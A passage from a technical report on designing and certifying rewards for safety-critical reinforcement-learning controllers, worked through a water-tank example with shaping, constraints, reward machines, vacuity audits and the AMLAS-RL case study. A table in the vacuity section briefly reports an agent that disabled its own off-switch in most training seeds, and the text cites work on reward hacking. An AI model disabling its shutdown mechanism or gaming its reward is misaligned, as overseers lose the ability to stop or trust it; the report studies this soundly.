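Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the total depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which ones are optimal. If runs end, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero.

An ordinary penalty for exceeding 90 cm does not have this form. If two runs start at the same level and one stays below 90 cm while the other overflows, the penalty lowers only the second run's total reward. A potential-based term would add the same total to both.

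Suppose the team tries to discourage high levels with a potential of −10 at 85 cm and above and 0 below. With γ = 0.99, the policy loses 9.9 units on entering the zone, receives 0.1 for each further second there and receives 10 on leaving. After discounting, these amounts sum to zero over the whole visit. Since throughput alone favours flooding the tank, a term for R1 has to change which policy is best, which a potential-based term cannot do.

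Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless it only rescales the original reward by a positive factor. A team can therefore record a potential-based term as a training aid without tracing it to a requirement, but it has to show that any other bonus does no harm.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies, but not the outcome of a particular training run. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. Changing the potential can therefore lead imperfect training to a different policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful robot controllers have relied on simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee.

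### What a reward can express

Standard reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and, in some definitions, the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no equivalent Markov reward.

A version of their example uses a tank with two inlet valves, A and B. To share the wear, the operator wants one valve used by day and the other by night, in either order. The state records only the shift. If "A by day, B by night" and "B by day, A by night" are both optimal, then either valve is an optimal choice in either shift. Using A for both shifts is then optimal too, although the operator has forbidden it. No choice of reward values avoids this, because standard reinforcement learning determines the best actions separately in each state.

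Adding information to the state can solve the problem. If the state also records which valve was used in the previous shift, a reward can penalise using it again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites follow-up work in which Abel and colleagues resolved one of their own counterexamples by constructing a new state.

R2 has the same gap. The timer in the tank's state counts from the last switch, not from the moment the level reached 85 cm. At 87 cm with the valve open, the closure may be late or still on time, and a Markov reward must give both cases the same value. The team can add a second timer, but one with four values could quadruple the 8,008 possible inputs. The team could instead penalise every second the valve is open above 85 cm, but that is a stricter requirement than R2, and they would have to record and justify the difference.

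Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient method that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it has to work through a list of acceptable policies. The tank policy's action is unconstrained at 1,651 inputs, so there could be as many as 2¹⁶⁵¹ acceptable policies, too many for the team to list.

With both timers in the state, a Markov reward of −1 per violation and 0 otherwise can express R1 to R3 on their own. The difficulty returns when the team adds throughput. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward ranks all policies the way the objective "maximise one quantity, provided another reaches a threshold" does. Four tank policies show why.

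| Policy | Overflow probability | Throughput | Return with w = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cautious | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| At the limit | 0.0001 | 50 | 47 |
| Over the limit | 0.0002 | 52 | 46 |

The correct order, from best to worst, is "at the limit", "cautious", "very cautious" and "over the limit". At w = 30,000, "at the limit" ranks first but "over the limit" ranks second, so training that just misses the best policy could end at the unacceptable one. Ranking "over the limit" below "very cautious" requires w above 210,000, but keeping "at the limit" above "cautious" requires w below 50,000, so no weight gives the correct order. A more elaborate Markov reward would not help, because Skalse and Abate proved that if any such reward gives the correct order, some weighted sum does too.

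This result concerns the full ranking of policies. A Markov reward that makes one particular deterministic policy optimal always exists, but the team would have to know that policy already. Skalse and Abate use the full ranking because training on complex problems rarely finds the true optimum.

They found similar limits for requirements about what a system could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. For the tank, one such requirement is "the operator can always still stop the inflow in time."

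### Constraints in place of penalties

In a constrained Markov decision process, the threshold stays in the problem. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, write it as follows, with a cost C of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

```
maximise    E[ sum of γᵗ · reward at step t ]
subject to  E[ sum of γᵗ · C at step t ]  ≤  d
```

The limit d can come directly from the hazard analysis. With d = 0.0001 and no discounting, the best tank policy has p = 0.0001 whether the throughput gain is 120√p or 180√p. The Lagrangian approach, a common solution method, raises the penalty weight during training while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy is below the limit. In the tank example, the weight would settle at 6,000 before the commercial change and at 9,000 after it. Imrie and colleagues list such constraints alongside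 simple penalties as ways to include safety requirements in training.

Ramirez and colleagues compared penalty and Lagrangian approaches on a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70 percent. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian approach reached it with 15 of 20 settings and achieved 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the closest penalty weight. A finer search might have found a suitable weight, and the experiment did not involve a controller, but it supports the argument that a requirement is easier to meet when it is stated as a constraint than when it is converted into a penalty.

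But the constraint applies to an average. Suppose one run in 20,000 starts with a surge, and the policy allows an overflow in all of those runs and no others. The overall probability of overflow is 0.00005, so the policy meets the constraint even though it fails every time there is a surge at the start. This may be acceptable for a SIL target, because the target is itself a probability averaged over operation, but not for R2, which requires a closure every time. Discounting weakens the limit further. When γ is 0.99, an overflow at second 60 counts as only 0.55 of an overflow, so a limit of 0.0001 on the discounted cost would allow an overflow probability of about 0.00018 at that time.

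Solving the constrained problem is also harder. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no weighted sum of the rewards produces the optimal policy, so the classical Lagrangian method also fails. The paper solves it by adding the changing weights to the state, which lets the policy respond to how well it has met each constraint so far. For the tank, this would give the frozen controller an internal memory, so the check of 8,008 inputs would no longer cover it. Even a successful solver satisfies the constraint only for the simulator and demand patterns used in training.

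#### Very large penalties

A large enough penalty can still enforce a limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and derives penalty weights above which every optimal policy satisfies the constraint.

A similar bound works for the tank. The optimal policy must score at least as well as one that never overflows, so its penalty wp cannot exceed its gain in throughput over that policy. In the example, that gain is at most 120 units, reached at p = 1. A weight of 120/0.0001 = 1.2 million therefore guarantees p ≤ 0.0001 at the optimum. The team can trace this weight to the tolerable probability and a physical limit on throughput, both of which it can write down.

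But this penalty is far stricter than necessary. The optimum moves to p = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, a 40,000th of the tolerable value, and the policy loses nearly all of the 1.2 units per run it could have gained within the limit set by the hazard analysis. A single overflow during training would also outweigh a million runs' worth of such gains, so the return is a poor guide for learning throughput.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that sets the reward to minus infinity once a run exceeds its cost limit. The aim is to rule out violations altogether. If the simulator includes a valve that occasionally sticks, every policy that opens the inlet has some chance of overflow. All of these policies then have an expected return of minus infinity, so it cannot be used to tell good ones from bad ones.

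### Priorities in place of weights

A lexicographic objective puts the requirements in strict order of priority. Training compares policies on R1 first, and uses R2, then R3, and finally throughput only to break ties. No gain in throughput can offset an overflow, so the new customer's demand could not have raised the overflow probability. The order can also come from the hazard analysis, which already rates the severity of each outcome.

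A lexicographic objective that ranks policies by overflow probability first considers delivery only when two policies tie exactly, which is rare. A policy with an overflow probability of 0.000010 ranks above one with 0.000011, regardless of how much each delivers. If opening the inlet valve always carries some risk, the best policy keeps it closed. To prevent this, the team has to treat all policies below some probability as equal, which brings back the threshold and the problem of estimating whether a policy meets it. Lexicographic objectives also need special algorithms, because Skalse and Abate proved that, outside degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can represent them.

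Berducci and Grosu combine priorities with thresholds. In their example, a cart must carry an upright pole past a hanging obstacle, which it can do only by tilting the pole. Safety comes first (the pole must not fall or hit the obstacle), then reaching the target, then comfort, which means keeping the pole nearly upright. They derive the reward from these ranked requirements, an approach examined in the next section. Their algorithm is designed to return only policies that meet the safety thresholds with high probability, and it evaluates each candidate using data collected by another policy. The guarantee is statistical and relies on the recorded data representing the real plant.

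### A written reason for each weight

If the team keeps penalties, it can at least document them. The record for w = 6,000 would include R1, the tolerable probability of 0.0001, the estimated gain of 120√p, the calculation that connects them, and a note that a change in demand requires a new estimate. With such a record, the new customer would have triggered a review and a new weight of 9,000. The trace from R1 to the reward would be intact, but the trace from the reward to the trained parameters would still be missing.

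Several methods help produce these records. Senczyszyn and colleagues turn hazards found in testing into new reward terms. For example, if wind made a drone land too hard, they would add a penalty for touchdown speed, retrain and test again. They state that their method provides no formal guarantee for arbitrary neural policies. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) lists 27 questions about design decisions, ten of them on safety, and requires evidence for each answer. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, treat the choice of reward and cost as critical to the safety case, because an overprotective choice wastes the benefits of learning and a lenient one adds risk.

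*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to design the reward. The designer starts from a task description, derives the outcomes that matter, selects a small set of terms that covers them without redundancy, and narrows the weights by asking people which of two results they prefer. This would remove the overlap between the R1 and R2 penalties and the bonus for closures. But the reward is still a weighted sum, so the four-policy example applies to it. People's preferences are also a poor source for a limit of one in 10,000, because few people can judge the difference between that and one in 5,000.

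*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a hand-written reward, trains a policy on it and uses people's comparisons to correct the reward. This may take fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. For certification, each correction is a change to the specification, so the team would have to explain which requirement it serves.

None of these records shows what the trained policy does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log the real task measurements separately from the reward. For the tank, the tests of R1 to R3 already use those measurements, and an assessor can judge them without knowing the reward weights.

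## Does generating the reward from a formal specification restore the trace?

Generating the reward from formulas restores part of the trace, because every reward term then comes from a named requirement. It doesn't link the reward to the network's parameters. A policy can also receive the full reward without ever encountering the situation that a requirement addresses.

### Robustness as the reward

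The most direct method rewards a run with its robustness value, the margin by which it satisfies a formula. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. They wrote the task as a formula, from which a program derived the reward. The reward is the smaller of two margins, one for staying within 0.2 units of the goal and one for keeping clear of the obstacles. The arm learned faster and reached a higher robustness than with two hand-written rewards. However, Li and colleagues judged the policies by robustness, which their method trains the arm to maximise, so the comparison favours their method.

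For the tank, the reward for R1 and R2 together would be the smaller of their two scores. As before, a closed valve scores +1 and an open one −1.

| Run | R1 | R2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level stays at 40 cm | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Level rises quickly to 86 cm, valve closes on time | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Level rises quickly to 89 cm, valve closes on time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level reaches 92 cm, valve closes on time | −2 | 1 | −2 |
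| Level reaches 92 cm, valve closes late | −2 | −1 | −2 |

One requirement can hide another's effect on the reward. The runs that reach 86 and 89 cm earn the same reward, although the second has only a quarter of the margin on R1. After an overflow to 92 cm, the reward no longer depends on whether the valve closed on time. In the cart example from Kapoor and colleagues, a position limit of 0.1 hides large changes in the pole's angle for the same reason.

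The first run receives by far the highest reward because the level never comes near 85 cm. This reward function therefore trains the policy to satisfy R2 vacuously.

Averaging over runs can also lead training to favour a policy that sometimes violates R1. Suppose one policy always scores 1, while another scores 45 in nine runs out of ten and overflows by 2 cm in the tenth, scoring −2. The second policy averages 40.3, so training favours it. For this reason, *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) maximises the probability of satisfying the formula and uses average robustness only as an additional measure.

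Robustness also depends on the whole run, so Li and colleagues can give the reward only at the end. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) draws on an algorithm that calculates the range of possible final scores for an unfinished run. If the tank's level has peaked at 86 cm so far, the run's final score on R1 will be between −10 (if the level reaches the top of the wall) and 4 (if it never rises above 86 cm).

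Robustness is therefore not a Markov reward, and standard learning algorithms need one. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the usual remedy is to add recent states to the current one, but this becomes impractical for long time windows. Adding just the two previous level readings would increase the number of possible inputs to the tank policy from 8,008 to as many as 8 billion.

### R2 as a reward machine

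An automaton needs far less memory because it records only what matters for the formula. It has a few states and moves between them as events occur. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the common method, in which a program translates the formula into an automaton, runs it alongside the environment and gives a reward when the automaton accepts the run. An ordinary learning algorithm then maximises that reward.

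Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, generalise this idea. A reward machine is an automaton that outputs a reward at every step. In one example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state and moves to "has coffee" when the robot picks up the coffee. It outputs a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration, the run ends without a reward.

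For R2, the machine has to remember how long a closure has been due. With one reading per second, four states are enough.

| Current state | Next reading: closed | Next reading: open, below 85 cm | Next reading: open, 85 cm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | Idle | 2 seconds left |
| 2 seconds left | Idle | 1 second left | 1 second left |
| 1 second left | Idle | Violated, reward −1 | Violated, reward −1 |
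| Violated | Run ends | Run ends | Run ends |

All other steps earn 0. Once a closure is due, it remains due even if the level falls back below 85 cm, because R2 makes no exception for that case. The next table shows the machine in a run with a timely closure and a run with a late one.

| Second | Timely run | State and reward | Late run | State and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9 cm, open | Idle, 0 | 84.9 cm, open | Idle, 0 |
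| 1 | 87.4 cm, open | 2 seconds left, 0 | 85.4 cm, open | 2 seconds left, 0 |
| 2 | 89.9 cm, closed | Idle, 0 | 85.9 cm, open | 1 second left, 0 |
| 3 | 88.9 cm, closed | Idle, 0 | 86.4 cm, open | Violated, −1 |

The late run stays well below 90 cm, so a penalty for overflow alone would have missed the fault.

A reward for acceptance alone would instead give 1 at the end of every run that never reached "violated". Each run would last two extra seconds, so that any closure still due either happens or is missed. The average return would equal the probability of satisfying R2. With the −1 version and no discounting, the average return is that probability minus 1, so both versions have the same best policies. The −1 version helps learning because the penalty arrives when the fault occurs.

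Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the policy has to take the machine's state as input as well as the environment's. For the tank, the machine's state replaces the hand-made second timer from the previous section and triples the number of possible inputs to 24,024. The violation state adds no inputs because the run ends there. In the plant, the machine would have to run alongside the frozen network. The machine is ordinary code, and a reviewer can trace each of its states to R2.

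Reward machines can distinguish only a finite number of histories, so they can't count events without limit, but R1 to R3 don't require that. Counting seconds also assumes readings at regular intervals. Bozkurt and colleagues use clocks to handle irregular readings, and their translation covers all of signal temporal logic, including nested time limits. In their simulations, policies trained this way satisfied long specifications more often than policies trained on robustness. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) also aims to cover the whole logic, but takes the reward from a "spatiotemporal tube", a band of permitted values that changes over time.

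### Ranking safety, target and comfort

If a single automaton encodes R1, R2 and R3, the reward needs no weights to balance them, because a run either satisfies all three or fails. But a run in which a valve switches a second too soon then gets the same reward as one that causes a flood, although the hazard analysis rates the two failures very differently.

*Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (2021) uses ranked requirements instead. Engineers write each one with a keyword: "ensure" for safety, "achieve" for reaching a target once, "conquer" for reaching it and staying there, and "encourage" for comfort. A program scores each requirement between 0 and 1 in every state and multiplies that score by the scores of all more important requirements.

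Suppose the empty tank has to fill to 70 cm (the target), preferably without frequent switching (comfort). The target score is the level divided by 70, up to a maximum of 1, and the comfort score is the timer divided by 3. The potential of a state is:

```
potential = target + target · comfort
```

At 35 cm the target score is 0.5, so a fully rested valve adds 0.5 to the potential, compared with 1 at 70 cm. Comfort therefore adds little to the potential until the policy has made progress towards the target.

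The program gives the change in potential as reward at each step. By the shaping theorem from the previous section, these rewards do not change which policies are best, so the ranking guides learning but cannot enforce safety. Berducci and Grosu therefore take the safety requirements out of the potential and enforce them through constraints like those in the previous section.

They also use the ranking to score finished policies. A run earns 1 for meeting all safety requirements, ½ for reaching the target and up to ¼ for comfort, so an unsafe run scores at most ¾. In the original study, hierarchical shaping outperformed earlier methods on five simulated control tasks, and policies trained with it also worked on small real race cars. However, the keywords cannot express deadlines, so the team would still need the reward machine for R2. They could then write the requirement as "ensure the machine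 is never in the violated state".

### What the trace gains

The forward trace now runs from the hazard to R2, to its formula, and to a machine that gives a reward of −1 at a precisely defined moment. If the safety team lowers the trip point to 84 cm, an engineer changes one number in the formula and regenerates the machine. The backward trace also works. The previous section's bonus for on-time closures would stand out at once because no formula produces it.

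Another advantage, according to Alur and colleagues, is that anyone can check the finished policy against the same formula independently of training. The drawback for certification is that these tests can't catch an error in the formula itself. If an engineer mistypes the 2 seconds in R2 as 3, both training and the tests will accept late closures. The team therefore needs a second person to write or review the test formulas.

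The program that translates formulas into rewards can also cause systematic failures. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues proposed a translation for reinforcement learning in 2014, and Hahn and colleagues showed with counterexamples in 2019 that it was not entirely correct. Under the draft third edition of IEC 61508, the translation program would probably count as an offline support tool, like the simulator.

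Formulas do not solve the problem of proxy measurements either. A reward machine receives events such as "level is 85 cm or more" from a labelling function, which computes them from the sensor readings. With the foam described in the previous section, the machine for R2 would start counting only at a true level of 88 cm.

#### Refining a specification automatically

A correct formula may give training too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes a robot that must cross a nine-room building through a middle region, part of which is a trap the robot can't escape. The specification allows the robot to enter the trap, so the policy often gets stuck.

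Ambadkar and colleagues' tool, AutoSpec, analyzes failed runs and tries four kinds of repair in turn. It can shrink a target or safe region, add a waypoint, shrink the region where a stage begins, or search for another route. They prove that any run satisfying the repaired specification also satisfies the original.

This proof helps with certification because it supports the second of the 4+1 principles, on preserving intent. The rule that the policy must not open the tank valve above 80 cm is a refinement of this kind. But AutoSpec draws its new boundaries around states from sampled runs, so it could set a boundary at 78.6 cm for no engineering reason. The team would have to justify that number or replace it before recording the boundary as a requirement.

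### The best policy may still violate the formula

Maximising the probability of satisfying a requirement does not guarantee that the controller will always satisfy it. If the simulated valve sticks open in one run out of 1,000, even the best policy may satisfy R1 in only 99.9 percent of runs, and training may not find the best policy. The objective also leaves out the tolerable probability from the hazard analysis.

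Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the maximum return of 1 under their reward machine satisfies the specification with probability 1. But the team certifying the policy can only estimate its return from a limited number of runs, so it needs as many failure-free runs as for any other policy.

The formulas for R1 to R3 also omit throughput, so the team has to add it separately. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, study how to maximise an ordinary reward among the policies that are most likely to satisfy a formula. They add the two objectives together:

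```
objective = ordinary return + λ · score for satisfying the formula
```

Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ gives the right answer if the best policies score at least some gap ε higher than all others. λ must exceed the range of the ordinary per-step reward divided by ε(1 − γ). If the tank earns between 0 and 1 unit of throughput per second, γ is 0.99 and the gap is 0.0001, λ must be above 1 million. In practice nobody knows the gap, so they leave λ for the user to tune. The user is therefore again picking a weight by hand, this time between the formula and throughput.

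They also report that trained policies often ignore the formula entirely because its reward is so rare. In one of their simulations, an agent has to visit a red, a green and a yellow region repeatedly while avoiding a blue one, and earns ordinary reward in small purple regions. When trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, it learned to collect the ordinary reward and neglected the task. Their method, CyclER, rewards partial progress through the automaton and did better than earlier shaping methods in three simulated control domains.

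### Requirements without an end time

For some temporal-logic formulas, no number of samples fixed in advance can guarantee a high probability of learning a nearly optimal policy. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard. An algorithm meets this standard if, in every environment, it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy. The paper proves that an algorithm can meet the standard for a formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula.

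A plant with two inlet valves shows why. Suppose the seal of one valve can burst and flood the tank, with probability p each time the policy uses the valve. The other valve never fails. Until a seal bursts in training, the valves look identical and the learner can only guess. To choose the right valve with probability 1 − δ, it needs at least this many samples:

```
N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)
```

With δ = 0.05, that is 2,302 samples for p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million for p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples is enough for every plant. The wrong valve will flood the tank over unlimited time however small p is, but in a run with 60 uses and p = 0.000001, the probability of a flood is only 0.00006, so a wrong guess hardly matters.

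Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on a problem of this form, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of learning a good policy rose steeply as p fell.

Every requirement in the tank formulas ends at a time T, so the theorem permits a guarantee for runs of that length. R1 in its original wording, "the level never exceeds 90 cm", has no end time, so the theorem rules out a guarantee without further knowledge of the plant. An algorithm can still give one if the team knows a lower limit for every transition probability. Field data on failure rates might supply such limits for known faults, but not for faults nobody has thought of.

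Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements without an end time, and that discounting can reverse the ranking of policies, whatever reward machine the team uses. Suppose one policy has a 1 percent chance of flooding a tank immediately and otherwise never floods it, while another always floods it after 1,000 seconds. With a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the first policy's expected loss is 0.01 and the second's is only about 0.00004, so training favors the policy that is certain to flood the tank. A discount factor closer to 1 fixes this example, but the problem returns in a plant where the flood comes late enough.

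Optimizing the long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum solves this for "always" and "eventually" requirements. For requirements that something happen again and again, Alur and colleagues show that no single reward machine works in every environment, even with averages. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* describes how several well-known methods avoid such problems by training on a relaxed objective, which matches the formula only as certain settings approach a limit they can never reach.

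Guarantees are possible for narrower problems. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal sample bounds for objectives that require repeated visits to certain states under a constraint, provided the learner can sample any state and action in a simulator. It leaves problems with multiple constraints, such as the tank with its three, to future work.

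These limits matter less for certification than they may seem to, because they concern what a training algorithm can guarantee before anyone examines its output. A team that freezes the tank policy and proves that the closed loop satisfies R1 doesn't need that guarantee.

### Did the clause ever matter?

Engineers who verify hardware and software have known about vacuous satisfaction for decades. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant, who in 1994 considered formulas of the form "whenever p, then q" in systems where p can never occur. The usual check replaces q with "false". For R2, this changes "when the level reaches 85 cm, the inlet closes within 2 seconds" to "the level never reaches 85 cm". If a run also satisfies the altered formula, R2 had no effect on the result.

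*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies such a check to individual test runs and concludes that a run is useless for testing the requirement if it never meets the precondition.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, extends the idea to trained policies. The vacuity of a clause is the share of successful runs in which it made no difference:

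```
vacuity = 1 − P(the clause mattered, given that the run satisfied the formula)
```

If 980 of 1,000 tank runs satisfy R1 to R3 and the level reaches 85 cm in 49 of those 980, the vacuity of the closure clause in R2 is 1 − 49/980, or 95 percent. Bacchiani also calculates the lowest vacuity that any equally successful policy could achieve, which shows whether the environment made the clause irrelevant or such a policy could have exercised it.

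#### Two equally good routes

The main example is FrozenLake, a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani adds a clause requiring an agent that visits a square called "act" to visit one called "reset" later. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same task reward, but only the first shows that the agent performs the reset.

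Bacchiani trained 50 policies with each of three rewards and compared every policy with others of nearly equal success and return. With a reward for acceptance alone, in 44 of 50 seeds (training runs with different random numbers) the reset clause was more vacuous than in the matched policies, by 0.24 on average. Adding a shaping reward for progress towards acceptance had the opposite effect, with vacuity 0.17 lower on average. The task reward alone made no clear difference. The choice of reward therefore influenced whether the policy exercised the clause, even when success and return were nearly equal.

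The audit also covered other published tasks and a set of published specifications. Bacchiani distinguishes six situations, each of which requires a different response.

| Situation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good policies differ in vacuity | FrozenLake | Test the trigger condition deliberately |
| The environment fixes the clause's role | A taxi that never meets its maintenance warning | Do not credit training |
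| Vacuity varies, but not with the reward | A robot that collects coffee and mail in either order | Do not attribute the difference to the reward |
| The task reward conflicts with the formula | An agent that disabled its own off-switch in 47 of 50 seeds | Reconcile the two objectives |
| Some rewards never produce a satisfying policy | A grid with bombs and colours to visit in order | Change the training method |
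| Removing the clause is not a valid experiment | Most clauses in published specifications | Design another experiment |

The clearest result in favour of shaping came from the grid with bombs, where shaping found a satisfying policy in all 28 seeds. The task reward and the acceptance reward found none, even after 1 million and 2 million training episodes respectively. On a larger grid with a moving enemy, shaping succeeded in all 11 seeds and the other two rewards in none.

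One of the published tasks is a water tank whose level must stay within limits and whose valve must hold each new position for a minimum time, much like R1 and R3. Both rewards based on the formula produced policies that almost always satisfied it, and the switching clauses mattered in every successful run. A working tank controller has to switch its valve, so normal operation tests a clause like R3. It may not test R2, because a policy can run the tank for years without letting the level reach 85 cm.

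#### Why retraining without the clause proves little

A team might try to show that the reward for R2 influenced the policy by training once with R1, R2 and R3 and once without R2. Bacchiani proves that this comparison can fail even when the reward works as intended. Any run that satisfies all three requirements also satisfies R1 and R3, so a policy that satisfies all three with probability 1 earns the maximum reward under both specifications and is optimal for both. The same holds with the shaping reward, because it does not change which policies are optimal.

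The two training runs could therefore end with the same policy, or with different policies that are each optimal under both rewards. In the second case, the policies may differ only because the runs happened to find different optimal ones.

Bacchiani then checked how often published specifications permit such an experiment. In a sample of 173 specifications, only 631 of 4,526 clause occurrences (14 percent) passed a syntactic screen. In most of the others, weakening one clause produced the same formula as weakening another, so the experiment could not isolate either. This does not make the specifications poor task descriptions. The theorem may still apply to clauses that passed the screen.

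To measure how a formula influences training, an experiment must compare objectives that exclude each other, rather than simply delete a clause. When one reward required the agent to visit "act" and another forbade it, 50 training runs with each produced clearly different behaviour.

The environments are all small and tabular, meaning the learner stores a separate value for every state and action instead of using a neural network. The FrozenLake result also comes from a single environment, although it persisted when Bacchiani changed the size of the reward and the learning algorithm. Larger systems would require estimates in place of exact values. The tank policy is a neural network, but its input space is small enough that the team could do nearly the same calculation exactly, provided it has a finite model of demand.

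### Forced-trigger tests

An assessor should not accept a pass on R2 as evidence until the level has reached 85 cm with the valve open. The team therefore needs to report the vacuity next to the pass rate and add tests that force the trigger. At the example's 95 percent vacuity, a team that needs 299 demands for SIL 2 would need about 5,980 successful runs from normal operation, but only 299 if every run starts in a state that triggers R2.

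The starting states have to resemble real demands, or the statistical claim fails. A policy that always closes the valve at 80 cm will never reach 85 cm with the valve open through its own actions. Real demands would come from outside, for example when an operator fills the tank by hand to 86 cm and then hands control back with the inlet open. The hazard analysis should supply these situations and their frequencies. The policy has also been trained least in these states, so it is more likely to fail there.

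Bacchiani also recommends choosing a policy that exercises the clause, or retraining towards one. This advice is risky for a safety function. A tank policy that reaches 85 cm more often provides more evidence about R2, but it also depends more often on a timely closure, as does the policy trained with a bonus for closures. The team should keep the cautious policy and force the trigger only in the tests.

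## What evidence have reward-trained controllers produced so far?

As far as published evidence shows, nobody has taken a reward-trained controller from hazard analysis to a passed functional-safety assessment. In the most complete example, a simulated delivery vehicle met its requirements on average but not in tests that started close to an obstacle. Companies have run learned controllers in real plants for months, but they mainly report savings and stable operation, and at least one company relies on the plant's existing safety functions.

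### AMLAS-RL and the delivery vehicle

AMLAS-RL is the reinforcement learning version of AMLAS, the York method for building safety cases. Imrie and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team takes the system's safety requirements from the hazard analysis and allocates some of them to the learned component.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into a form that developers can train for and test.
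3. **Data management.** The team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.
4. **Model learning.** The developers choose a reward, train one or more policies and run the internal tests.
5. **Model verification.** A separate team checks the chosen policy against the requirements.
6. **Model deployment.** Engineers install the policy and test the whole system in realistic scenarios.

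Each stage ends with a written safety argument and its evidence. If a policy fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

The largest change from AMLAS is in stage 3. Because the policy generates its own training data, the team plans how the policy will gather experience and how others will test it. The developers cannot see the verification plan while they work, so they cannot tune the policy to pass particular tests. In the tank example, the verification team might start runs at 86 cm with the inlet open.

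Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on their simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle, the goal, one obstacle and eight unsafe zones start each mission in random positions. The policy receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the goal, the unsafe zones and the obstacle, and sets the speeds of the left and right wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step.

The three requirements are:

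- **SR1.** The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- **SR2.** The vehicle spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- **SR3.** The vehicle hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1 per mission.

SR2 comes from a hazard and operability study, which found that about 20 steps in total could put the goods at substantial risk. SR3 protects the operators who would have to recover a damaged vehicle. SR3's original wording is ambiguous, but the later checks use the reading given here.

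The developers trained the policy with this reward at each step:

```
reward = β · (reduction in distance to the goal)
         − 0.1 if the vehicle is in an unsafe zone
         − 10  if it hits the obstacle
```

The policy was trained for 500 episodes and tested in 1,000 internal trials before it went to the verification team. That team ran 500 trials with random positions and 250 that started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

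It also used model checking, which calculates the probability of an outcome from a mathematical model. Each state in the model consists of the vehicle's status, its remaining energy and its distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimated the probabilities of moving between states from another 5,000 trials.

| Evidence | Goal reached | Mean steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
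| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 per mission | At most 10% |
| 1,000 internal trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| 500 general verification trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| 250 trials started near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

### What the targeted trials found

Three of the four sets of results appear to satisfy every requirement. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails SR1 and SR2 in the fourth set, the trials near the obstacle. They advise returning to stage 3 to revise the training and test plans, so the example never reaches deployment.

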